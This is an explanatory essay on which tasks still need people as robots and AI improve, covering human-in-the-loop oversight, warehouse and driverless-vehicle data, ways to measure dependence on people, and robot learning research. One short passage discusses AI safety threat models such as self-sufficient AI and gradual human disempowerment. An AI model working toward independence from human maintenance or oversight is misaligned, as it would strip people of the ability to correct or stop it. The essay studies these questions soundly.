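# Which tasks still keep people in the loop as robots and AI improve, and what their removal would mean for oversight

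## What does it mean to keep a person in the loop, and why do safety arguments count on it?

A person is in the loop when a machine's action waits for that person's decision or physical help. A person is on the loop when the machine acts by itself while the person watches and can step in. People are out of the loop when the machine acts and nobody is ready to change what it does. The word "loop" comes from control engineering, where a controller repeatedly measures something and acts to correct it, as a thermostat does with room temperature.

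The term "in the loop" goes back at least to 1965, when a review of artificial intelligence for NASA divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) traces the term from there into American defence policy. "On the loop" is newer and largely military. Human Rights Watch and IHRC, a Harvard law clinic, used it in 2013 for a weapon that selects targets and fires while an operator watches and can stop the attack. In 2020 the general in charge of North American air defence told US senators that the forces had to move from "in the loop" to "on the loop" because decisions that waited for a person came too late.

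Outside the military, people use the phrase more loosely. Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* collected three meanings from technology companies: someone prompts a chatbot, someone takes over from an AI agent at key moments, or someone checks the finished work.

DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, wants the Pentagon to drop the terms, mainly because the label depends on which process the loop is drawn around. Adaptive cruise control, for example, keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead while the driver steers. The driver is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but only on the loop if the process is holding speed and distance. The complaint is fair, but the terms work well enough once one specifies which action must wait for which person, and that is easiest to do with a single machine.

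### One robot's shift

Park, Kulick and colleagues' *Vulcan Pick* describes an Amazon robot that takes ordered goods out of fabric shelves about two and a half metres tall. Each compartment typically holds two to eight items, some perhaps identical, jammed together behind elastic bands. Mobile robots bring the shelves to the station. Amazon automated carrying the shelves long ago, but not reaching into them. By October 2026 the company had more than a million robots but only a few thousand arms that grasp goods or parcels, according to *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026), an account of an interview with an Amazon robotics executive on the Chinese business site Huxiu. The station in the study ran in a working warehouse for about six hours each weekday from October 2024 to March 2025.

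How much of the job the robot can do depends on perception and adaptation. Perception means using camera images and force readings to work out what lies where, such as which patch is the bottle the customer ordered, which edge belongs to a book in front of it, and where there is a gap above them both. Adaptation means changing a movement when the scene changes. Vulcan Pick's camera is mounted on the arm and takes ten pictures a second during a grasp, so the software can plan a new path if the bottle slips or turns. Over 5,157 attempts, this correction raised the number of successes from 4,447 (86%) to 4,690 (91%).

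People play five roles around machines like this one: doing the part the machine cannot, handling exceptions, supervising, maintaining and authorising.

Before a shelf moves, software checks photographs of its compartments and rules out any item that it cannot identify, that sits behind something else, that has no room to come out, or that offers no surface for a suction cup. People at ordinary picking stations pick those items instead. The designers planned for this, aiming for a system that could handle up to 80% of customer requests. Of the requests that reached the robot's station, its software failed to find a workable plan for more than 60% without the filter and fewer than 20% with it.

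Some requests pass the filter and still fail. Of every hundred that reached the robot between January and March 2025, 71 or 72 ended with the right item safely on the conveyor. In 19, the software found no plan it could rate as safe and released the shelf. In seven, the arm tried and failed, most often because the suction cup did not grip the item properly or the item jammed on its way out, and sometimes because the arm pulled out a neighbouring item too. Problems with the elastic bands or the system caused the other two failures. When a request fails, the warehouse software sends the order to a person at a manual station. Amazon describes this in its publicity as the robot asking a human partner to "tag in". The shelf then has to make a second trip, which adds traffic on the floor.

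Some exception handling is physical work. An undated Amazon profile, written when the company had about 100,000 robots, describes the job of Gregory Moss, one of 25 to 30 people on a shift who wear a special vest. If an item falls onto the floor where the robots drive, Moss switches on the vest, walks out and picks it up, while nearby robots slow down, take another route or stop.

Supervisors work while the machines keep running. Amazon's description of Proteus, a robot that moves carts, mentions "floor monitors" who keep its surroundings clear and look out for stray objects and spills. Supervisors can also review a machine's actions long afterwards. From December 2024, Park's team went through every pick attempt by hand and labelled what had gone wrong. This was too late to stop a grasp, but it let them change the software before the next one. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping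 an Eye on AI*, call this kind of work systemic oversight. They use real-time oversight to mean that someone can halt or override a single action before it does harm.

People also maintain the equipment. In its early months, Vulcan Pick had calibration errors, damaged suction cups and lost connections between programs, all of which people had to fix. Amazon says its robots have created hundreds of new kinds of job, including on-site maintenance engineers.

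Nobody approves Vulcan Pick's individual grasps, but a person authorises each item before it reaches the sister machine that fills the shelves. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes how this person stands at the head of the conveyor, takes each item out of a plastic tote, checks it for damage and for anything the robot isn't allowed to handle, such as liquids, and only then puts it into the system. One person feeds three robots. The office equivalent is more familiar. In an early demonstration of Operator, an OpenAI agent that books tables and buys tickets, the agent gave control back to the user for passwords and payment details, according to Axios.

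These roles make DiNapoli's problem easy to handle. Nobody is in the loop if it covers only a single grasp by Vulcan Pick. But if it covers a customer's order, the order waits for a person in about 28 of every hundred requests sent to the robot, and in all the requests that the filter held back.

### Being there and being able to stop it

The person who feeds the shelf-filling robots stands a few metres away from them along the conveyor. Hudson and colleagues found that the elastic bands did not open fully in about 5% of insertions. The robot went ahead anyway, since 60% of those insertions still worked, but some of the failures flung the item back out. An insertion takes one to four seconds. Standing nearby does not by itself let the person prevent a drop, because they would also have to see into the compartment, have permission and a means to halt the arm, and halt it within that time.

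The phrase "human in the loop" tends to merge four separate questions: whether someone is present, whether they know what is happening, whether they have the authority to stop the machine, and whether they can do so in time. The differences hardly matter when a machine drops a toy, but they do matter when it controls a vehicle or a weapon. A guard may be in the building but unable to see the controls. A clerk may know that a decision is wrong but have no authority to change it. The operator of a fast machine may have a stop button and permission to use it, but only half a second in which to press it.

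*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) holds that a person oversees a system effectively only if they meet four conditions. They need causal power, meaning real influence over what happens, and epistemic access, meaning enough understanding of the situation. They also need self-control and intentions that fit the role, since someone who is unwilling to act will not reduce any risk. Causal power covers both authority and time, which different people supply. A manager can grant authority in an afternoon, but the time available depends on how fast the machine moves and how early it gives a warning.

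Gaube and colleagues draw finer distinctions about both information and action. For information, they ask whether the relevant signs reach the overseer, and whether the overseer notices them and interprets them correctly. For action, they ask whether the overseer has the permission, skill and willingness to step in, and whether any available step would help at that moment. They warn most sharply about arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it, which create what they call an "illusion of human control".

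In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), people oversaw a drone that crashed. Those who had no meaningful choice felt less informed about the situation, and less causally connected to the crash, than those who had one. The finding concerns people's sense of responsibility and does not show that a real choice would have saved the drone. But it suggests that overseers can tell when their role is nominal, and those who notice may well stop trying.

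The law also relies on people. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, to catch what technical safeguards miss. An organisation can appoint an overseer in a week, but it takes more work to design the role so that this person has the information, authority and time to do it properly.

### Why a position survives

A job working alongside a machine can survive because the machine fails without a person, because a person is cheaper, because a rule requires one, or because customers or workers insist on one. Several of these reasons may apply to the same job, but it is useful to distinguish them because they stop applying in different ways.

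The manual picking stations exist because the machine fails without them. Engineering improvements eliminate such work, usually a little at a time. Park and colleagues plan to relax their filters as the robot becomes more reliable, and each change will move another class of items from people to the machine. Mobile robots are improving too. Engadget's *Amazon's new Proteus warehouse robot is fully autonomous* reports that the new version can work throughout a warehouse, while the old one was limited to the docks, and that Amazon plans to start using it in Europe in the first half of 2027.

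For the same reason, a job can employ more people for a while. More machines mean more breakdowns, and in the profile of Moss, an Amazon engineering director expected to need up to three times as many maintenance technicians. It is unclear how long this growth will last. At Amazon's warehouse in Tracy, California, where workers are moving into technical jobs, a senior manager called the long-term effect on employment uncertain, according to IBTimes UK's *'Who Knows?'* (2026).

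Cost, by contrast, can keep people in work that a machine already does. In March 2025 Hudson's robots stowed 224 items an hour, compared with 243 for people on the same floor, and they could reach every row of the shelf. The team calculated that people would work about 4.5% faster if the robots filled only the top rows, where people need a stepladder. An owner who split the work that way would be keeping people on the middle rows to save money, even though the robots could fill those rows too. A cheaper robot arm or a rise in wages could end that arrangement within a budget year, without any technical advance.

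A rule can keep a person in a job after a machine can do most of the work. Tech Brew's *What we get wrong about machines taking our jobs, part 2* described commercial drones in 2021, when US regulators, with few exceptions, required a pilot to keep each drone in sight, so every drone needed its own pilot. Colin Guinn, a former head of the drone maker DJI's North American business, estimated that in 90% of commercial flights the pilot did little more than load a flight plan and press a button, and called the pilot the biggest expense. Better flight software could not eliminate the job while the rule remained, but regulators could eliminate much of it at once by changing the rule. Even so, Guinn did not expect any drones to operate entirely without a person in the loop within ten years.

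Insistence is the hardest of the four to forecast. A patient may refuse to let a machine take blood, or a union may write the size of a crew into a contract. Such demands last as long as the people making them can make it hard to refuse. They can end when patients get used to the machine or a contract expires, and we can't predict when by measuring the machine.

Predicting how long a job will last therefore requires knowing why it exists. Better robot hands threaten the job of the person at the manual picking station, but they would not have affected the drone pilot's job.

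### What safety arguments assume

Arguments about AI safety often assume that some of these positions will last. One assumption is that AI systems need people to keep them running. This would not be true of self-sufficient AI, meaning systems with enough chips, power and robots of their own to maintain and copy themselves if no people were left. Another is that governments and companies will keep serving people because they need them. The fear that this need will fade is behind talk of gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence as machines take over the work. The third is that when an automated system fails, someone present can stop it.

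A job may support one of these assumptions but not the others. If a drone can fly its route alone, the pilot whom the rule stations beneath it is not evidence that machines need people. That pilot might still prevent a crash, given a clear view, working controls and a few seconds' warning. A robot stops working without the technician who replaces its suction cups, but that technician may be nowhere near it when something goes wrong.

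## How can one tell whether a task still needs people?

The most direct way to tell is to ask how far output would fall if people left a process (the removal test). By this test, the drone hardly needs its pilot, but the picking robot needs its technician. Companies rarely run the test on purpose because they would lose production, so most claims about what machines can do alone are based on other figures.

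### What the usual figures leave out

The usual measure for driverless cars is the intervention rate, which is how often people step in per mile, hour or task. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) collected a version of it for years by requiring companies testing self-driving cars to report each "disengagement", in which the safety driver took over because of a technical failure or some other concern. The reports for the year to November 2025 covered more than 9 million miles, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). The state has since dropped the requirement. The reports mixed routine and precautionary takeovers with real failures and "did not provide meaningful safety insights", according to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*. A company could look worse than its competitors simply because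 its safety drivers were more cautious.

Once the safety driver leaves the car, it is harder to decide what counts as an intervention. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes remote staff who answer requests from the car's software, which can then use or reject their advice. Counting requests, answers or accepted answers would give three different rates, and none would show what happens when nobody answers. A car that needs help once a day, and cannot move until it comes, depends on people more than one that sends a request every ten minutes but can keep driving without a reply.

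The operator ratio is the number of machines in service for each person on duty to help them. In 2004, Olsen and Wood called the number of robots one person can run "fan-out". They related it to how long a robot stays active after an instruction and how long the instruction takes to give. If two minutes of attention keep a robot busy for twenty, one person can run about ten robots. This only works if the robots need help at different times, because if a storm stops all ten at once, nine have to wait.

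The ratio of remote staff to cars also depends on rules, so a gap between two ratios doesn't reflect technology alone. Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty for 3,000 cars in February 2026, or one for every 43. Chinese regulators long required about one for every three, partly because they worried about taxi drivers' jobs, according to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*.

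Labour hours per unit of output cover more kinds of work, including cleaning and repair, but the figures come from payrolls. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, the economist Joshua Gans points out that two jobs can have the same wage and paid hours while people work different amounts of time on different tasks. Hours can also shrink almost to nothing while the person remains indispensable. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, the journalist Timothy B. Lee gave the example of a mine in Chile. Robots might do 99% of the work there, he argued, but someone still has to be on site for the rest. One per cent of an eight-hour shift is less than five minutes, which is too short to make commuting to a remote mine practical.

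Another approach is to split jobs into tasks. O*NET, the US government's database of what each job involves, has about 18,000 task statements for some 900 occupations. Workers have rated how often they do about 12,500 of these tasks, but the database does not record how long each one takes. In *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) therefore assumed that all tasks within an occupation take the same amount of time each time they are done. On that assumption, the three biggest tasks make up about 31% of the work in an average occupation.

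Bouquet and Sheffi's method counts an hourly task as 2,080 occurrences a year and a yearly task as one. A technician might check a gauge for ten seconds every hour and spend two weeks a year overhauling the machine. The checks would take less than six hours a year and the overhaul eighty, but the method would give the checks 2,080 times the weight. Bouquet and Sheffi acknowledge that they may undercount rare, long tasks, and they try other assumptions about duration. Even exact durations would not show that the machine fails without its overhaul.

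Researchers often go through such lists and mark the tasks that are "exposed" to AI, meaning that AI could do them or speed them up. Exposure is a poor guide even to where people use AI. It accounted for only 14% of the variation in AI adoption between occupations in Lindenlaub, Oh and colleagues' *Beyond Exposure* (2026). An index that also included workers' productivity relative to their pay and the cost of using AI accounted for almost 60%.

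Counting robots is a poor way to tell whether a task still needs people, because many robots aren't doing a job. Research and education brought in 73.6% of the humanoid revenue of Unitree, a Chinese robot maker, according to eWeek's *Humanoid Robots Go Public*. ChinaTalk's *Unitree Goes Public* (2026), citing the company's stock-market filings, reports that most of its other customers buy robots "for show". Even a robot in paid work may have a person watching over it. MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Machines Can't Do (Yet) in Real Work Settings* describes a weeding machine in lettuce fields with a helper who walked behind it, looking for mechanical or software trouble.

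### Taking the people away

On the AI blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra sets out three thresholds for the removal test. A sector reaches *adequacy* when machines alone can produce something, however little. It reaches *parity* when losing the machines would hurt output more than losing the people. It reaches *supremacy* when output would rise if the people left.

Farming has not reached the first threshold. Cotra argues that if nobody could do any farm work, tractors and combine harvesters would stand idle and output would fall by 100%. If farmers had to give up their machines and work like medieval peasants, yields would probably fall by well over 90%. The two losses add up to more than 100% because people and machines depend on each other. Machinery can therefore increase the harvest more than tenfold without bringing farming to the threshold.

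In chess, by contrast, a computer playing alone wins more games per dollar than one with a human partner, because the best the partner can do is agree with every move.

At parity, people might still do many parts of the work better, and losing them would hurt, but less than losing the machines would. Cotra sets "full automation" of AI research somewhat beyond that point, where the leading company could fire all its technical staff and progress would slow by less than 25%, a figure she calls arbitrary. Writing in 2026, she thought AI research was close to adequacy but probably not there, and expected AI agents left alone to get badly stuck within weeks. She was unsure because no company would hand over its research when machines could only just keep it going, so adequacy could arrive without anyone noticing.

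Strikes sometimes come close to a real test of removing people from a task. For a strike on 18 September 2025, the Paris transport operator RATP forecast normal service on metro lines 1, 4 and 14, while every other line was to run between a fifth and half of its trains, and only at certain hours (*Cross-sector industrial action*, 2025). Trains on the three normal lines have no driver on board but depend on a control centre (Île-de-France Mobilités, *Metro*). The forecast is therefore good evidence that those lines can run without drivers, but not that they can run without people.

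### Ninety-nine steps out of a hundred

A hypothetical factory line makes pumps in 100 steps, and machines do 99 of them. At step 60, a worker takes a minute to press a soft rubber seal into a groove, which no robot on the line can do. The line finishes 480 pumps in an eight-hour day.

Without the worker, half-finished pumps pile up before step 60 and output falls by 100%. With the worker but no machines, if the worker can do each step by hand in a minute, a pump takes 100 minutes and the line makes just under five a day, a fall of 99%. The line is in the same position as the farm.

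An average score hides the steps that still need a person. If each step scores 1 when a machine can do it and 0 when it can't, and machines can do 99% of the steps, the average is 0.99 but the product is 0. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) study work that follows the product, where one weak task lowers the value of all the others. They conclude that exposure scores, which add up the risk task by task, overstate how many people machines will displace from such work. The pay of those who remain may even rise, because each remaining human task matters more.

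The position of the human step matters too. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence in which AI can take over unbroken runs of steps, or "chains". The worker at step 60 splits the pump line into one chain of 59 steps and another of 40. Automating that step would join them into a chain of 100.

This assumes that every pump needs the worker. Suppose instead that machines can do every step on 99 pumps out of 100, and the line can set aside the one they can't finish. Output without the worker would then be about 475 pumps a day. Vulcan Pick is more like this second line, since its failed requests go to a person elsewhere while the robot moves on to other shelves. The claim that "machines do 99% of the work" would be true of either pump line.

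A buffer can delay the effect of removing a worker. If 960 pumps with their seals fitted are waiting after step 60, the last forty steps can continue for two days. Removing the worker doesn't reduce output over those two days, but reduces it by half over four days and by 90% over twenty. A removal test therefore needs a stated length. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, similarly measure a single robot's autonomy by its "neglect time", or how long a person can leave it alone.

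A redesign can permanently end a task's need for a person. Suppose the designers replace the soft seal with a stiff ring that the existing robot arm can snap on. The arm succeeds with 95% of pumps, and the line rejects the rest. Output without the worker is now 456 pumps a day, a fall of only 5%, although robots are no better at fitting soft seals than before. But if the line also jams about every ten days and a technician has to clear it, removing the technician too would stop production within a couple of weeks.

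### How trackers go wrong

Some of the evidence in public reports is misleading. Staged demonstrations are the most familiar example. Unitree's humanoids have danced on China's televised Spring Festival Gala, but Lee notes dancing is fairly easy for robots, while picking something up without crushing it is hard. A machine can also work well and still spread slowly. Lee saw Starship's sidewalk delivery robots working on a university campus and expected them to be everywhere soon. Six years later they were not, and Lee suspects maintenance labour and thin profits were partly why.

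A task can also look automated because the people doing it work elsewhere. Presto Automation sold a system that took orders at drive-through restaurants, and told investors that its "non-intervention" rate was above 95%. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found in *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) that this figure counted only interventions by restaurant staff. When Presto introduced its own software in September 2022, workers abroad, mainly in the Philippines and India, read a transcript of each customer's words and entered every order. A more advanced version, tested from June 2023, still needed them for about 70% of orders. One executive had warned colleagues that the AI was doing "NONE of the work". Presto settled the case without admitting or denying the findings. Measuring labour hours only inside the restaurants would have missed these workers and suggested that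 machines were taking the orders.

Some companies publish no figure. Senator Edward Markey asked seven driverless-vehicle companies how often their remote staff step in, and all seven refused to answer, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. A tracker should leave that entry blank, since a missing figure can easily become a zero when someone copies it.

Changing denominators cause mistakes that are harder to notice. California's disengagement reports covered test driving but not commercial service, so when a company moved its best cars into service, their miles and any interventions were no longer counted. The rate for the remaining cars could get worse while the fleet as a whole improved. Job statistics have a similar problem, because exposure to AI can be measured as a share of employment or of wages. Bouquet and Sheffi found that tasks exposed to software built on language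 models made up 42% of employment but 52% of the wage bill.

A task that someone has designed away is also easy to mistake for one that a machine has learned to do. Before driverless trains took over Paris's line 4, builders raised and strengthened platforms and fitted more than five kilometres of platform doors across 29 stations, according to RATP (2024). The line no longer needs drivers, but that does not show that the same trains could run safely past open platforms. Lee suggests that cheap robots with clumsy hands could do most tasks if people gave the world's machines bigger knobs. If that happened, a tracker should record fewer people at work and no improvement in robot hands.

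### What a public tracker would record

In April, the California DMV announced rules requiring companies to report system failures, hard braking, collisions, miles travelled and "immobilisations" of driverless vehicles (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Counting immobilisations comes closer to a removal test than counting takeovers, because it records cases in which the software could not carry on alone.

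Other useful entries would apply to any kind of work. Gans wants figures on how people spend their time before and after a company adopts AI, along with measures of the quality of the remaining work. Cotra wants to know how much high-level decision-making AI companies hand to their systems, according to 80,000 Hours' *Beyond benchmarks*. For the invented pump line before its redesign, with no stock of sealed pumps, a full record might look like this:

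| What to record | Entry for the pump line |
|---|---|
| Task, with its start and end | Turning delivered parts into finished pumps |
| Denominator | All pumps started, including rejects: 480 a day |
| People, by role, employer and location | One seal fitter and one technician, both employees on site; no remote staff |
| Time working and on standby | Fitter: eight hours a day. Technician: one hour every ten days, otherwise on call |
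| Interventions | Planned: 480 seals a day. Unplanned: one jam every ten days |
| Effect if nobody responds | No fitter: the line blocks at step 60. No technician: it stops at the next jam |
| Output without people | Zero after one day; zero after one month |
| Output without machines | Just under five pumps a day |
| Why each position exists | The machines fail without it |
| Decisions left to people | Stopping the line; accepting or rejecting a batch |
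| Changes to the product or site | None so far |
| Evidence | Factory log for one month, plus an outside inspector's count on one day |

In most cases, one can only estimate what output would be without people. Strikes, storms and network failures occasionally make it possible to check these estimates, as long as the tracker records which people were missing, for how long, and who was still working in the control room.

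## Which physical tasks still defeat machines, and how fast is that changing?

The worker who fits soft seals on the invented pump line does the kind of work that robots have always done badly. In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks traces the problem back to 1961, when Heinrich Ernst, a doctoral student at MIT, got a computer-controlled arm to pick up and stack blocks. The two-fingered gripper that most robots still use appeared a few years later. Factories now have millions of robot arms, but most repeat movements that engineers planned in advance, on parts that arrive in the same position every time.

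In *The Future of Employment* (2013), the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne listed the abilities they expected to hold automation back. With a group of machine-learning specialists, they judged whether computers could take over each of 70 occupations, then used O*NET's ratings to extend those judgements to 702. They put 47% of American jobs at high risk of automation. The jobs that looked safe depended on creative intelligence, social intelligence, or "perception and manipulation", which they measured by O*NET's ratings for finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces or awkward positions.

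Several of these barriers are weaker now, though the difficulty of working in cramped spaces has changed least. Software writes, draws and programs on request, so originality protects fewer jobs than it did. Chatbots can hold long conversations and persuade people, but Frey and Osborne also counted caring for others as social intelligence, and a chatbot can't help a patient out of bed. Perception has improved a great deal. Driverless taxis can handle city traffic, and robots can follow instructions in a kitchen they have never seen. Robots have also become better with their fingers, at least at some tasks, because engineers now mostly train them on recordings of people instead of programming each movement.

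### Teaching a robot by example

The recordings train a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. The American company Physical Intelligence built a recent one (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026, *π0.7*) from a Google model of about four billion parameters (adjustable numbers) that had already learned to connect pictures with text. The company added a smaller network of 860 million parameters to produce the movements.

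The examples come from people who teleoperate robots, controlling their movements directly from a distance. An operator might move a pair of small arms by hand while the robot's arms copy them, or wear a virtual-reality headset. A computer records the camera images, the position of every joint and the operator's commands. Someone then labels the recording with the task it shows, such as "clean up the kitchen" or "open the fridge door".

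During training, the model receives the images, joint positions and instruction from one moment in a recording and has to produce the movement that came next. Training raises the average of log π(a | o, c), where o is the robot's sensor readings, c is the instruction, a is the operator's next movements, and π(a | o, c) is the probability the model assigns to those movements. In π0.7, a is a sequence of 50 small commands, which is one second of movement on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands, and the model then plans again from new images.

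A robot that learns by imitation can at best do as well as the people it copies, and its errors compound. If a sleeve lands a few centimetres out of place, the next movement starts from a scene that no operator recorded, and the one after that goes further wrong.

Engineers deal with this by letting the robot try the job and learn from the results. In one method, described in *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), the robot makes some attempts alone and others while an expert operator watches and takes over when something is going wrong. People mark each attempt as a success or a failure. A second model learns from those marks to estimate how many steps remain until the job is done, with a failure counting as a very large number of steps.

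Suppose this second model estimates that an espresso is 500 steps from completion, and 50 steps later estimates 440. The robot has made 60 steps' worth of progress in 50, so its movements were ten steps better than expected. If the robot had fumbled the cup and the estimate had risen to 600, its movements would have been 150 steps worse than expected. The software labels movements "positive" if this difference clears a threshold and "negative" otherwise. The operator's corrections automatically count as positive. The robot's model trains on both kinds of movement, but when the robot goes to work, the engineers ask it only for positive ones.

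π0.7 makes heavier use of bad examples. People score recordings from one to five for quality and mark the mistakes in them, and the engineers always ask the working robot for a five with no mistakes. The model can then learn from a clumsy attempt without imitating its clumsiness. Without the labels, adding poorer recordings of laundry folding could make the robot worse.

### Help that makes itself unnecessary

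When an operator rescues a robot from a mistake, the rescue also provides data for training the next version of the robot's software to avoid that mistake. This training can make the same help unnecessary.

In the clearest case, Ai and colleagues asked a robot to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. None of the company's robot recordings showed this task, and the robot could not do it from a single instruction, but it could when a person talked it through steps such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer". The team then used those spoken instructions to train a model that gives the next instruction itself. On five tasks taught this way, the robot did roughly as well with the model's instructions as with a person's, and nobody had to teleoperate it through them.

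*BEE* (2026) trains a model to predict how a person would correct a robot's next movement. The method also measures how consistent people's corrections are. The robot has to stay close to a correction that people always make, but has more freedom to find a better movement where their corrections vary.

People are still needed for parts of this process. Amin and colleagues found that corrections were good for fixing large mistakes but did little for subtler qualities such as speed, partly because even experts do not correct consistently. Their system also needed people to judge attempts, step in, and put everything back for the next try. This work starts again with each new task. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes the same routine across the very different jobs of the company's customers: collect demonstrations, train a model, test it, and use the failures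 to decide what to record next.

People can also supply examples without going near a robot. Dyna Robotics (2026) trained a model on more than a million hours of first-person video of human activities, equal to about 170 years of waking life.

A remote operator may be needed because the machine fails without one, but the job may last only until the operator has dealt with enough failures. The last failures should take the longest to eliminate because they provide so few examples. Over a thousand attempts, a robot that fails once in ten produces a hundred examples of failure, while one that fails once in a thousand produces a single example, which may look nothing like the next.

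### Practised jobs and unfamiliar ones

Amin and colleagues tested their method on boxes, coffee and laundry. In the box test, the robot had ten minutes to fold a flat cardboard sheet into a box, stick on a label and stack the box in a crate. The team ran two rounds of training, each with 600 attempts by the robot alone and 360 with an operator's corrections. By the end, the robot succeeded about 90% of the time at both folding and labelling, and completed about twice as many boxes an hour as at the start. Training on T-shirts needed no corrections. After two rounds of 300 attempts, the robot folded more than 90% of them successfully and folded 50% more an hour.

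The same system made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded clothes in an unfamiliar home for over two hours without interruption. Long runs are better evidence than a success rate of whether a person could leave. A robot that took the full ten minutes over every box and failed one time in ten would fail about once every hundred minutes. The owner loses only a tenth of the output if the spoiled boxes can be thrown away, but somebody has to be nearby all day if a failure jams the crate.

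Each of those skills came from a model trained specifically for it. Five months later, Ai and colleagues reported that π0.7, a single general model, could match the specialized models without extra training for each task, and could fold laundry and build boxes faster than they did. Its training data included recordings of the specialized models doing these tasks.

They also took robots into four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in the training data, and gave them sequences of three to six instructions. π0.7 followed far more of these correctly than the company's earlier models. In another test, the model had to fold shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms for which the company had no laundry recordings. Ten of the company's most experienced operators, with an average of 375 hours of practice on various robots, tried the same thing for the first time. The operators succeeded 80.6%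 of the time and the model 80%.

π0.7 often succeeded more than 90% of the time on familiar tasks, and 60% to 80% on unfamiliar tasks or unfamiliar combinations of task and robot. Ai and colleagues concede that it is hard to say what counts as unfamiliar, because the training data are so large that they may include something similar.

These were a developer's tests of its own models. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much harsher test, run between 17 September and 28 October 2026. Staff tried robots in 124 places, including homes, libraries, food courts and factories. At each one, a staff member made up a task using whatever objects were around, then ran two models on it one after the other without knowing which was which. Staff made 5,699 of these comparisons. No model finished more than 13% of its tasks in any category, including picking things up, opening and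 closing them, handling cloth and using tools. The robots completed 30.7% of the tasks that staff rated four or lower out of ten for difficulty, and 0.4% of those rated nine or ten.

The results were very different when models were first trained on the test tasks. For each of 20 tasks, operators recorded 100 demonstrations on the test robot, in the test location, and each model then got 25 attempts. The best models averaged between 82% and 94% on three kinds of robot with fixed bases. On the fourth, a Unitree G1 humanoid, no model finished any task.

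Skill at one practised task poorly predicted skill at another. One model opened a drawer in all 25 attempts but never got a marker into its holder, while another never opened the drawer but got the marker in 22 times. Many failures were near misses. The best model on that robot brought a laptop's lid almost shut every time but closed it fully in only 17 of 25 attempts.

Nguyen's 13% and Ai's 60% to 80% come from different robots and tasks, and Nguyen's team tested π0.5, an older model from Physical Intelligence, rather than π0.7. The difference therefore shouldn't all be put down to developers choosing flattering tests. The trials by Nguyen's team also ended before Google DeepMind announced its latest model on 10 November. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls it the company's most capable yet and says it improves dexterity and reliability. The previous version could control a humanoid's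 whole body, but its dexterity still lagged, according to Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids*.

Nguyen and colleagues also connected their robots to three general-purpose AI models. On average, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 got 11 and 12 percentage points further through tasks than the specialised robot models they competed with, while xAI's Grok 4.7 fell 7.5 points behind. All three still failed most of the time. But if models built mainly for other purposes can already compete with specialised ones, robots may get better at unfamiliar tasks as a by-product of progress elsewhere in AI.

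Robots can learn a task quickly once someone has chosen it and is willing to demonstrate it. Almond, a robot maker in San Francisco, spent four days with Physical Intelligence's tools and got a robot smoothing the edges of spacers that go into its own assembly. Turning such results into a business is slower. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence was discussing a valuation of about $20 billion but had no revenue (Dina, 2026, *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*). The company says construction, surgery and warehouse automation would each need "an entire company" to tackle.

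### How much of the work needs hands?

Success rates in robot trials do not show how much of the world's work needs this kind of skill. One analysis estimates how much physical skill a whole economy would need if it existed only to build more of itself. It starts from US figures on what each industry buys from the others, and replaces the workers with computer chips and robots. The resulting economy is mostly construction, machinery, electrical equipment, computers and other heavy industry. It has no waiters, teachers or babysitters because it serves no consumers.

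The analysis then uses O*NET to split the remaining occupations into activities, weights each activity by the number of people who do it, and sorts the activities by what a machine would need to take them over.

| What the activity needs | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or only a remote worker | Over half | Paperwork, routine data collection, coordinating a plant |
| Control of a machine | 6% | Driving a vehicle, working a crane |
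| Perception | 8% | Reading an instrument, measuring a part |
| Movement and dexterity | 33% | Assembly, laying pipe, repairs |

About half of the hands-on third of labour is factory work, where owners can control the surroundings. Another 32% is outdoor work, and 18% is installation, maintenance and repair, which amounts to about 6% of all labour.

The percentages describe the kind of body each activity requires, assuming AI that can do essentially any job a person could do remotely. According to the analysis, such an AI could learn to drive cranes, fly aircraft and perform surgery, given suitable machines, because people already do these things from a distance. A crane, for example, would need only cameras and a connection. The general-purpose models in Nguyen's trials show that this assumption is far from true in late 2026. Even if it were true, the analysis's guess is that a few per cent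 of tasks would be beyond the machines available today.

Like Bouquet and Sheffi's count of tasks, the weighting leaves out how long each task takes. All other work can also depend on a small share of labour, as it does on the seal fitter's. If machines could do all the work in this economy except the 6% that is installation and repair, its factories would still need people to repair them when they broke down.

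### Working by touch

The human hand has about 17,000 sensitive touch receptors in its hairless skin, with about a thousand at the tip of each finger. Brooks describes two videos from a Swedish laboratory. In the first, a woman takes a match out of a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, after researchers have numbed her fingertips, she fumbles in the box, fails to pick up a match that has fallen on the table, struggles to turn another one the right way round, and takes about four times as long.

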